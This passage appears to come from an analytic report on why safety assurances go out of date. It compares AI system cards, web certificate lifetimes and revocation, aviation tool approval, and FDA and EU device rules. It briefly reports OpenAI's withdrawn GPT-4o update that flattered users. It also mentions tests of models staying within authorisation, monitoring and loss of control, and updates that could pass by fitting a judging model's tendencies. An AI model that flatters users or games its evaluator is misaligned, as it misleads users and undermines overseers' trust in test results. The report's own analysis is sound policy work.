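Later that month, OpenAI dropped plans to release a newer Astra model because, it said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI would have missed this problem if it had assumed that the new model would behave as well as the Astra model it had just released.

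### What customers can learn from a system card

Customers who want to rely on a system card need to know which version of the model it covers. The title page of the GPT-6 Astra card gives the model's name and the date, 3 September 2026. But one name can cover several versions, and Abraham and Bucknall found that no provider they studied published enough information for an outsider to match the model in use to its safety documents.

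OpenAI sometimes documents later changes by correcting a system card in place, as it did with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose change log lists revisions from 9 September. The company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also expanded its account of the tests' limitations, explaining that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A copy saved in the first six days has fewer caveats, even if the model is the same.

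An updated model may get a separate card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers the October update of two models, with sections on health advice, deception and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a full new card for its next release, with its own change log and an assessment under the Preparedness Framework. Separate cards make clear which results belong to which version, but someone who has only a link to the first card may not realise that there is a second.

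A system card update can also refer back to earlier cards. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025, the safety approach for GPT-5.2 was largely the same as that described in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A reader who wants the details has to read those cards and work out what has changed. This is a little like tracing a medical device's predicates, although the chain is much shorter and OpenAI names the earlier cards.

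Some evaluation results stay useful longer than others. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report both what a model can do without its safeguards and how well the safeguards work. It found that most companies reported only one.

The difference between what a model knows and what it refuses to do matters when a customer changes the model. In a small demonstration, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of questions on hazardous chemistry correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. If a customer's fine-tuning weakened o1's refusals, the low compliance rate would no longer apply. The chemistry score would still be a useful warning, but a customer whose model card reported only refusals would not have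 it.

Customers can also test a model themselves, and some have to. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. An agency that cannot see the model's code or data must test it another way, such as by sending it questions and examining the answers. These agencies do not depend entirely on the developer's card, but their own results will also go out of date if the model changes.

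It is less clear how many private companies run their own tests. A bank with AI specialists is more likely to do so than a small shop that adds a chatbot to its website, so an old card could do more harm at the bank, as with the large and small hospitals.

### Two updates to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained afterwards that the results of its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update anyway.

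The GPT-4o system card, dated August 2024, was outdated because it described an earlier version of the model, but it had also been too narrow from the start. Repeating its tests would probably not have revealed the model's flattery, because they did not measure it. An assessment under the Preparedness Framework, which deals with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, would probably not have revealed it either.

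Any harm the update caused is also hard to attribute to the card. OpenAI's staff had newer test results when they approved the update, and most people who took bad advice from ChatGPT had presumably never read a system card. They might have trusted the model just as much if the card had not existed.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, intended to make it respond better to people in distress. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts before releasing the update. By the company's own measure, it reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, so for 24 days its safety results for these conversations described a model that ChatGPT no longer used by default.

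This delay probably did little harm, because anyone who relied on the older results would have been too cautious. The same delay would do more harm after a bad update. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o after three days, so an addendum 24 days after its release would have come too late to warn anyone.

### The missing risk tiers for Astra

Governments have also begun to make decisions based on tests of AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, was the first leading US model to go through a government access process before its public release. Such a review covers the model as it is at release. To keep the review useful, the government would need a rule on which later changes require another one, like the FDA's rules for modified medical devices.

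California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, instead requires the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. To meet this requirement, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The framework sets out three risk tiers for every category except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

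In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had not assigned the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra a risk tier in any category. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said that the older Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer framework explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework.

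Leaving out the tiers withholds little information about cyberattacks, because the definition of tier 3 is almost identical to that of Critical in the Preparedness Framework. A reader who knows that Astra is Critical can work out its tier. The omission matters more for loss of control, which is not a category in the older framework.

OpenAI published a good deal of relevant evidence even for loss of control. The Astra card includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and about 28 pages on how well people can monitor it. But OpenAI did not publish its conclusion about which tier this evidence supports, or the safeguards that should follow.

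The framework's wording may help OpenAI's defence. The company commits to using risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also promises to publish "details" of its assessments but doesn't say they will include the tiers. It is up to California's authorities to decide whether this is enough under SB 53.

Missing documents may attract more criticism than old ones because they are easier to spot. Anyone can compare the four categories in the framework with the headings in a system card. An outsider would often have to repeat a test to show that its published result no longer holds, and some providers' terms of service discourage this. Bowen and colleagues also criticised a missing document, the system card that OpenAI had promised but not yet published for the model behind its Deep Research tool.

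Two examples are not enough to establish a pattern, and both involve the same company. Abraham and Bucknall's study of silent updates also shows that some researchers look for outdated documents. A better test would take a fixed group of models, record how many had missing documents and how many had outdated ones, and count the public complaints about each problem. If missing documents attract more complaints, a developer can avoid much of the criticism by publishing a card on time and then never updating it.

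### Why old cards are worth keeping

An old card is still useful as a baseline. OpenAI could measure the effect of its October 2025 update only because it also had results for the 15 August version. Customers can make some comparisons themselves because OpenAI repeats certain tests. For example, both the Astra card and the October card for Sol and Luna include an honesty test in which the model has a broken search tool. These comparisons work only if OpenAI keeps the test the same and the models have not all reached the maximum score.

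Old documents also let outsiders hold developers to their promises. OpenAI wrote in the original GPT-5 card that it was working on better tests for conversations about mental and emotional distress, so readers could check whether the addendum contained them. The Midas Project's complaint likewise depends on commitments OpenAI had published. If developers deleted outdated documents, or rewrote them without a change log, outsiders would have much less evidence of what developers had promised.

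People who use an old card in these ways already expect the model to have changed, so the card is unlikely to make them skip a check.

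## Expiry, withdrawal and renewal

An outdated assurance does harm only while people can still rely on it, so the obvious remedy is to end it in time, most simply by setting a fixed end date. Web security certificates provide the best evidence on how well this works, because hundreds of millions of them can expire in a month and public logs record when each was issued.

### Shorter lifetimes for web certificates

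When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a TLS certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that an encryption key belongs to the site's domain name. This claim can go out of date when someone sells the domain. The seller may still hold a key with a valid certificate, and could impersonate the new owner to any visitor whose traffic they can intercept.

Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, used public records to estimate how often outsiders hold the key to a domain's still-valid certificate. Each day they found over 300 domains with exposed keys, about 1,200 that had changed owner, and about 7,700 that had left a hosting company which still held a key. These counts are lower bounds, and the study did not measure how often anyone abused the keys. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, writes that we rarely hear of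 attacks using stolen keys and certificates.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) lists the steps as 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted yes.

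The Forum's main reason is that a certificate describes the facts when it was issued, and those facts are more likely to have changed the longer it lasts. Frequent renewal also limits how long certificates that authorities issued by mistake stay valid, and makes it easier to abandon an encryption algorithm that turns out to be weak.

Expiry works well for website certificates because browsers enforce it by showing visitors a full-page warning once the date has passed. Unlike buyers of other certified products, visitors do not have to find the date or work out how much less to trust an expired certificate.

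If domains change hands at random times, a certificate that goes stale has half its lifetime left on average, so total exposure falls in proportion to the lifetime. Cutting the lifetime from 398 days to 90 would reduce exposure by 77%. Ma and colleagues simulated the same cut and report a headline reduction of 75%. In their detailed estimates, the total time that certificates spend stale falls by less, between 29% and 67%, presumably because many certificates already lasted only 90 days.

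### What sets the interval

The formula from the worked example shows why such short lifetimes make sense on the web but might not elsewhere. When a check cost 10, a certificate was worth trusting for 4.3 months. If automation halves the cost to 5, that period falls to 1.6 months, and it falls to 0.8 months if flaws also arrive twice as fast. Once a check costs 2 or less, the 2% risk in even a fresh certificate justifies a check, so users should check every time.

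This formula is for a single user who pays for their own check. An issuer's renewal serves everyone who relies on the certificate, which shortens the best interval further. Suppose each renewal costs the issuer C and restores the product to its original condition, and *n* new users a month trust the certificate at face value. Renewing every *T* months costs C/T a month, while the ageing of the certificate costs users about nLλT/2 a month, where L is the cost of a flaw and λ the monthly rate at which flaws arise. The total is lowest when

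T = √(2C / (nLλ))

With C at 10, T is about three months for one user a month and about ten days for 100 users a month. A busy website has far more visitors than that, and its renewals cost almost nothing.

Website certificates are easy to renew because their claim, that the holder controls a domain name, is narrow enough for a computer to check. The certificate authority sends the web server a random number, software on the server publishes it under the domain name, and the authority looks for it there. Let's Encrypt, a large authority that relies on this method, chose 90-day certificates when it launched in 2015. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that this was short enough to push websites towards automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. The automation tools have since matured, and Let's Encrypt now offers optional six-day certificates and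 will reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

Automated renewal also seems to be more punctual. CertObserver's *When are TLS certificates renewed, and how often after expiration?* examined 317 million certificates that expired in May 2026. Owners renewed 0.4% of those lasting 90 to 100 days within five days after expiry, compared with 6.0% of those lasting about a year. But the rate was also 6.0% for certificates lasting 101 to 200 days, so a shorter lifetime does not by itself make owners automate. Under the 47-day limit, a site that still renews by hand will have to do so nearly eight times a year. If each renewal has a 6% chance of being late, the site has about a 38% chance of at least one lapse a year, compared with about 6% now. During a lapse, browsers warn visitors about a site that may have nothing else wrong with it.

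Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* reproduces a statement from TWCA, a certificate authority that abstained from the vote. TWCA argued that the last step, from 100 days to 47, was too drastic, and that websites unable to automate renewal might drop encryption altogether because browsers mark unencrypted sites with only a small warning. Visitors to such a site would be worse off than with an old certificate, since anyone on the network could read or alter the traffic without a key.

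### When nobody hears about a withdrawal

An authority can also revoke a web certificate before it expires, such as when the website's owner reports a stolen key or the authority discovers a mistake. It then publishes notice that the certificate is no longer valid. In some circumstances, the Forum's rules require it to act within 24 hours. Revocation protects visitors only if their browsers receive that notice.

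Browsers could download the authorities' lists of revoked certificates, but Mozilla's *CRLite* counts about 3,000 such lists, totalling 300 MB. Another system, OCSP, let a browser query the authority about each certificate it encountered. Ristić explains that this gave little protection because browsers would proceed with the connection when no answer came. Browser makers chose this behaviour because the authorities' servers were often slow or down. An attacker who could intercept a visitor's traffic could therefore get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the query. Google turned the queries off in Chrome in 2012. Even a successful query could return an answer several days old, because authorities prepared the answers in advance.

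In August 2025, Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service, which had been handling about 12 billion queries a day. Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, since the certificate authority could see from every query which website someone was visiting.

Firefox has used a better method since version 137. It keeps a compressed record of all revoked certificates on the user's computer and updates it every 12 hours, downloading about 300 kB a day. According to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, Chrome's equivalent list contains about 1% of revocations. A short list would be enough if it included every dangerous case, but certificate authorities give no reason for about half of revocations, so nobody can reliably identify the dangerous ones.

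Even a perfect revocation list contains only the certificates that someone has revoked. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) followed 675,000 certificates for newly registered domains whose registrations had then ended. Authorities revoked only 4.3% of the certificates, and half stayed valid for 75 days or more after the registration ended. Revocation typically cut this time by 92%. Somebody who has abandoned a domain has little reason to report it, and the next owner may not know that the old certificate exists.

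A bad assurance stops misleading users only if the issuer withdraws it and they hear about it. If issuers withdraw half of the assurances that go wrong, and half of the users hear about each withdrawal, three-quarters of the people who relied on bad assurances still rely on them. The odds are probably worse for people who buy medical devices or locks, because nothing checks a list of withdrawn assurances for them, as a browser can for website certificates.

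Valapu and colleagues also compared web certificates with other systems that rely on domain names. ENS lets people use a domain name as the address of a cryptocurrency wallet. Maven Central, a library of Java software, lets publishers use a name once they have proved they control the matching domain.

| System | When it checks who controls the domain | Share of stale links |
|---|---|---|
| ENS, older method | Once | 24% |
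| Maven Central | Once | 15% |
| Web certificates for new domains | At issue, with a fixed expiry | About 3% |
| ENS, newer method | At every use | None, by design |

The systems differ in age and in who uses them, so the design does not explain the whole difference. Maven Central has about 20 years of accumulated links, while the web figure comes from six months of data. But links in the systems that check once have no end date, so most of the stale ones will stay stale. This can be dangerous on Maven Central, where someone who buys a lapsed domain can gain the right to publish new versions of software that other programs download automatically. The researchers found 214 names with new releases after their domains were re-registered, but did not establish how many were attacks.

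### Ending an assurance when something changes

An assurance usually stops being accurate because the product or its use has changed, so a date is only a rough guide to when it expires. DO-330, a standard for software tools that help engineers build or check aircraft software, ties a tool's approval to such changes. As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarises the rule, the approval carries over if the tool, its requirements and its environment are all unchanged. If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent and that the requirements still apply. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must work out which parts of the old evidence are still valid and renew the rest.

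Suppose a company uses an approved testing tool in certifying an aircraft, and moves the tool, unchanged, to new computers. The approval lapses unless the company shows that the move doesn't affect the results on which the certification depends. By contrast, most certificates and clearances stay in force until somebody finds a fault.

DO-330 makes the company that knows most about the change investigate it, and that company can usually do so most cheaply. But the company also wants to keep its approval, so the rule's reliability depends on how well reviewers check its argument. The company must also notice the change, so a customer of an AI provider that updates its models unannounced could not comply unless it monitored the model.

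Zietsman proposes a similar rule for AI, but only for the written instructions and policies that govern AI systems, such as the standing instructions an agent reads before each task. Each document would name the events that end its validity, the longest permitted time between reviews and the person who must start a review. The proposal leaves out the AI systems themselves. Aviation's method traces every piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for a trained model. A company could therefore keep its instructions up to date while relying on an old evaluation of the model that follows them.

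### A register of what each result depends on

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method that covers the whole AI system. A company would keep a register with an entry for each piece of evidence. Each entry would record the exact model, instructions, tools, permissions and data used in the test, along with the date of the evidence, a review date and sometimes a firm expiry date. It would also list the parts of the system the result depends on, and how strongly it depends on each.

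When a part changes, the company looks up the response in a table. Srivastava suggests these defaults, which a company could make stricter:

| How far the evidence depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only at the margin | No effect | No effect | Review |

"No effect" means the company only records the change. "Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the current use of the system until a set deadline, but cannot support any new decision until someone repeats the test. "Invalid" evidence no longer supports its claim, and the company must treat the claim as unresolved rather than safe.

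Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle refunds. One test might show that the company's server rejects any refund over a limit, whatever the agent writes. That result stays valid when the model changes, because it depends on the server. Another test might show that the agent recognises fraudulent requests. A major change of model would invalidate this result, so the company would repeat only the second test.

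Selective retesting can save a lot of money, because tests for rare failures need many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than 1% of the time, a company needs 299 trials without a failure, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995.

The method relies on the company judging correctly in advance what each result depends on and how large a change is. A model update that looks small can alter behaviour a lot, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. A series of patches could also add up to a major change without triggering a retest, and Srivastava leaves companies to set their own limit for this. Any change larger than a patch forces a retest of evidence that has no listed dependencies, which gives some protection against careless entries.

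Nobody has tested whether the register leads to better decisions. Srivastava acknowledges this, calls the thresholds illustrative and lists hypotheses for others to test. A useful trial would give some teams the register and others a fixed expiry date, then compare how many harmful changes each group caught and what the tests cost.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA already lets manufacturers get some changes to a device authorised in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, such as retraining an AI program on new scans, and explains how it will test each one and what counts as a pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of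 AI-Enabled Devices* notes that plans also include requirements for labelling or for notifying people of changes.

If a change to a device fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the device as it is, according to non-binding FDA guidance described in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026).

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the updated program had to meet the accuracy targets the FDA had accepted for the original. The developers also used each patient's data in only one stage of training or testing, and checked that the update did no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. Hospitals therefore get both a newer program and new evidence for it, which neither a frozen clearance nor an unregulated update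 would give them.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted plans for 30 of the 295 devices cleared in 2025, or 10%, in its *2025 Year in Review*. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of device, so the apparent fall may not be real. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a research letter that called the low use a "missed opportunity". Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their programs. Others may not know which changes they will want early enough to include them in a plan.

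The test in the plan also has to stay sound. Some developers now use one language model to judge another's answers, and may choose updates based on those judgments. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard for checking the judging model. An update could then pass because it fits the judging model's tendencies, without helping patients. The paper proposes that manufacturers evaluate any such update independently on clinical grounds, but acknowledges that this proposal also still needs testing.

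### What the EU and California require after a model changes

Developers of general-purpose AI models now have some legal reasons to update their safety documents. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, requires signatories to give the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail.

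A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's reasoning. Possible causes include further training, new tools, a serious incident, or the discovery that the original tests were weaker than they seemed. If the signatory is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI's framework includes the same exceptions. Each update needs a date, a version number and a log of what changed and why.

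California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also review their general safety framework at least once a year and publish any material change to it, with their reasons, within 30 days.

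The EU code and SB 53 treat an unchanged model differently. Suppose researchers find a new way to draw out a dangerous ability from a model that has been on sale for a year. The EU code could require a new report, because the old reasoning no longer holds. SB 53 would not, because the developer has released nothing new. SB 53 also leaves developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer that counts few modifications as substantial can make many changes under one report.

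However, customers may see more under SB 53, because its reports are public. The EU report goes to the AI Office, and signatories need to publish a summary only if this helps to assess or reduce the risks. A customer in Europe could therefore keep reading an old system card after the AI Office has received a newer and more worrying report.

A separate part of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring or medical devices, to state the accuracy that users can expect. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, this requirement applies from December 2027 at the earliest, after an amendment in 2026. The paper argues that if a provider keeps retraining its system, the stated accuracy should describe what the training process reliably produces, because a figure for one version does not describe the next. A figure for the training process would go out of date more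 slowly, but the provider would need to train and test several versions to calculate it.

### Europe's expiring device certificates

Expiry can do serious harm when renewal is slow and expensive. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies certify most medical devices above the lowest risk class, and a certificate lasts at most five years. When stricter rules took effect in May 2021, manufacturers had until May 2024 to replace certificates issued under the previous rules.

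The European Commission counted nearly 23,000 old certificates due to expire by that deadline. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 new certificates. Even if all of those had been issued since May 2021, replacing the rest at that pace would have taken almost 15 years. Some manufacturers would have dropped old products anyway, and the pace was likely to rise, but hospitals had good reason to fear shortages. Devices with small markets, such as those for children with rare heart defects, were especially at risk because their sales might not cover the cost of a new certificate.

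In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. Its device could not present an unacceptable risk or have changed significantly in design or purpose. Even with these conditions, a certificate issued in 2017 could support sales until 2028.

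Extending a certificate can be better than letting it expire, as the worked example shows. A product with a 12-month-old certificate has a 22.9% chance of a flaw. If expiry takes it off the market, and users who cannot carry out a check switch to an uncertified product with a 30% chance of a flaw, their expected loss rises from 22.9 to 30. For a patient with no other treatment, the loss could be much greater. Expiry helps only if users have a better alternative, or if the threat of it makes manufacturers and notified bodies do the work in time. Each extension weakens that threat, because a manufacturer that expects another one has less reason to hurry.

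In December 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the five-year limit. Certificates would normally have no end date, and notified bodies would instead review each device at intervals that depend on its risk. The change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Under the five-year limit, a late review takes a device off the market, so safe devices can disappear because of a queue. The proposal would prevent that, but a device with an overdue review could then stay on sale with an old certificate that looks current. A public register that showed the date of each device's last completed review, and marked overdue reviews, would reduce this risk without taking the device off the market.

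### New dates on old evidence

A renewal without a fresh check can be more misleading than no renewal. In the worked example, an issuer renews a certificate after 12 months without looking at the product. Two months later, a user who correctly allows for the certificate's apparent age of two months puts the chance of a flaw at 5.8% and skips their own check. The true chance is 25.9%, and skipping the check raises their expected loss from 10 to 25.9. Visitors to sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal faced this problem when the company missed its annual reviews.

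If users cannot tell which renewals involved a check, a newly renewed certificate is still worth trusting as long as fewer than about 38% of renewals at 12 months are made without one. Above that level, the average chance of a flaw exceeds 10%.

Web certificates had a milder form of the same fault. Under the old rules, an authority could issue a 398-day certificate based on a domain check that was already up to 398 days old, so the evidence could be more than two years old when the certificate expired. The CA/Browser Forum therefore shortened both periods. From 2029, an authority can reuse a domain check for only ten days, so the evidence behind a 47-day certificate will be at most 57 days old. Let's Encrypt will go further, cutting its own reuse period from 30 days to seven hours by 2028, according to *From 90 to 45*. Checks on other details, such as a company's legal name, can still be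 up to 398 days old when an authority issues a certificate.

If the Forum had shortened only certificate lifetimes, authorities could have issued certificates more often without learning anything new. Issuers of other assurances could avoid this problem by printing two dates, one for the document and one for the latest test supporting it. For a medical device, the second date might be years earlier than the first.

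### Taking an old assurance down or marking it

Once an assurance is out of date, the issuer can remove it or leave it up, clearly marked as outdated. The better choice depends on who will read it. At 12 months in the worked example, a user who could have checked the product but ignores the mark loses 12.9 more than they would with no certificate. A user who cannot check gains 7.1 if the old certificate leads them to this product instead of an uncertified one. If 20% of users gain in this way, leaving the marked certificate up does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 11% of all users ignore the mark and skip a check they could have made. After about 17 months, the product is no safer than an uncertified one, so the old certificate no longer helps users who cannot check.

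No study has measured how many people ignore such a mark. The experiment with warnings about flattering AI is not encouraging, because the warnings changed people's opinions of the system more than they reduced its influence.

Marks can also fail because nobody adds them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that gathers evaluation results for 5,816 AI models and has a field for whether a model or test is maintained, deprecated or superseded by a newer version. Developers fill in this field voluntarily, and the tool hides it when they leave it blank. A reader who sees no mark therefore cannot tell whether the test is current or its developer never updated the entry. It would be more useful to show "status unknown" when the field is blank.

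Issuers can often keep the record of a lapsed assurance without presenting it to buyers as current. A certification body can take its seal off a product's packaging and remove the product from the list that buyers choose from, while keeping the full report in an archive with the reason the certification lapsed. NIST does something similar with its historical list of encryption modules. Researchers and existing users can still find the old results there, and a hurried buyer is less likely to mistake them for current ones.
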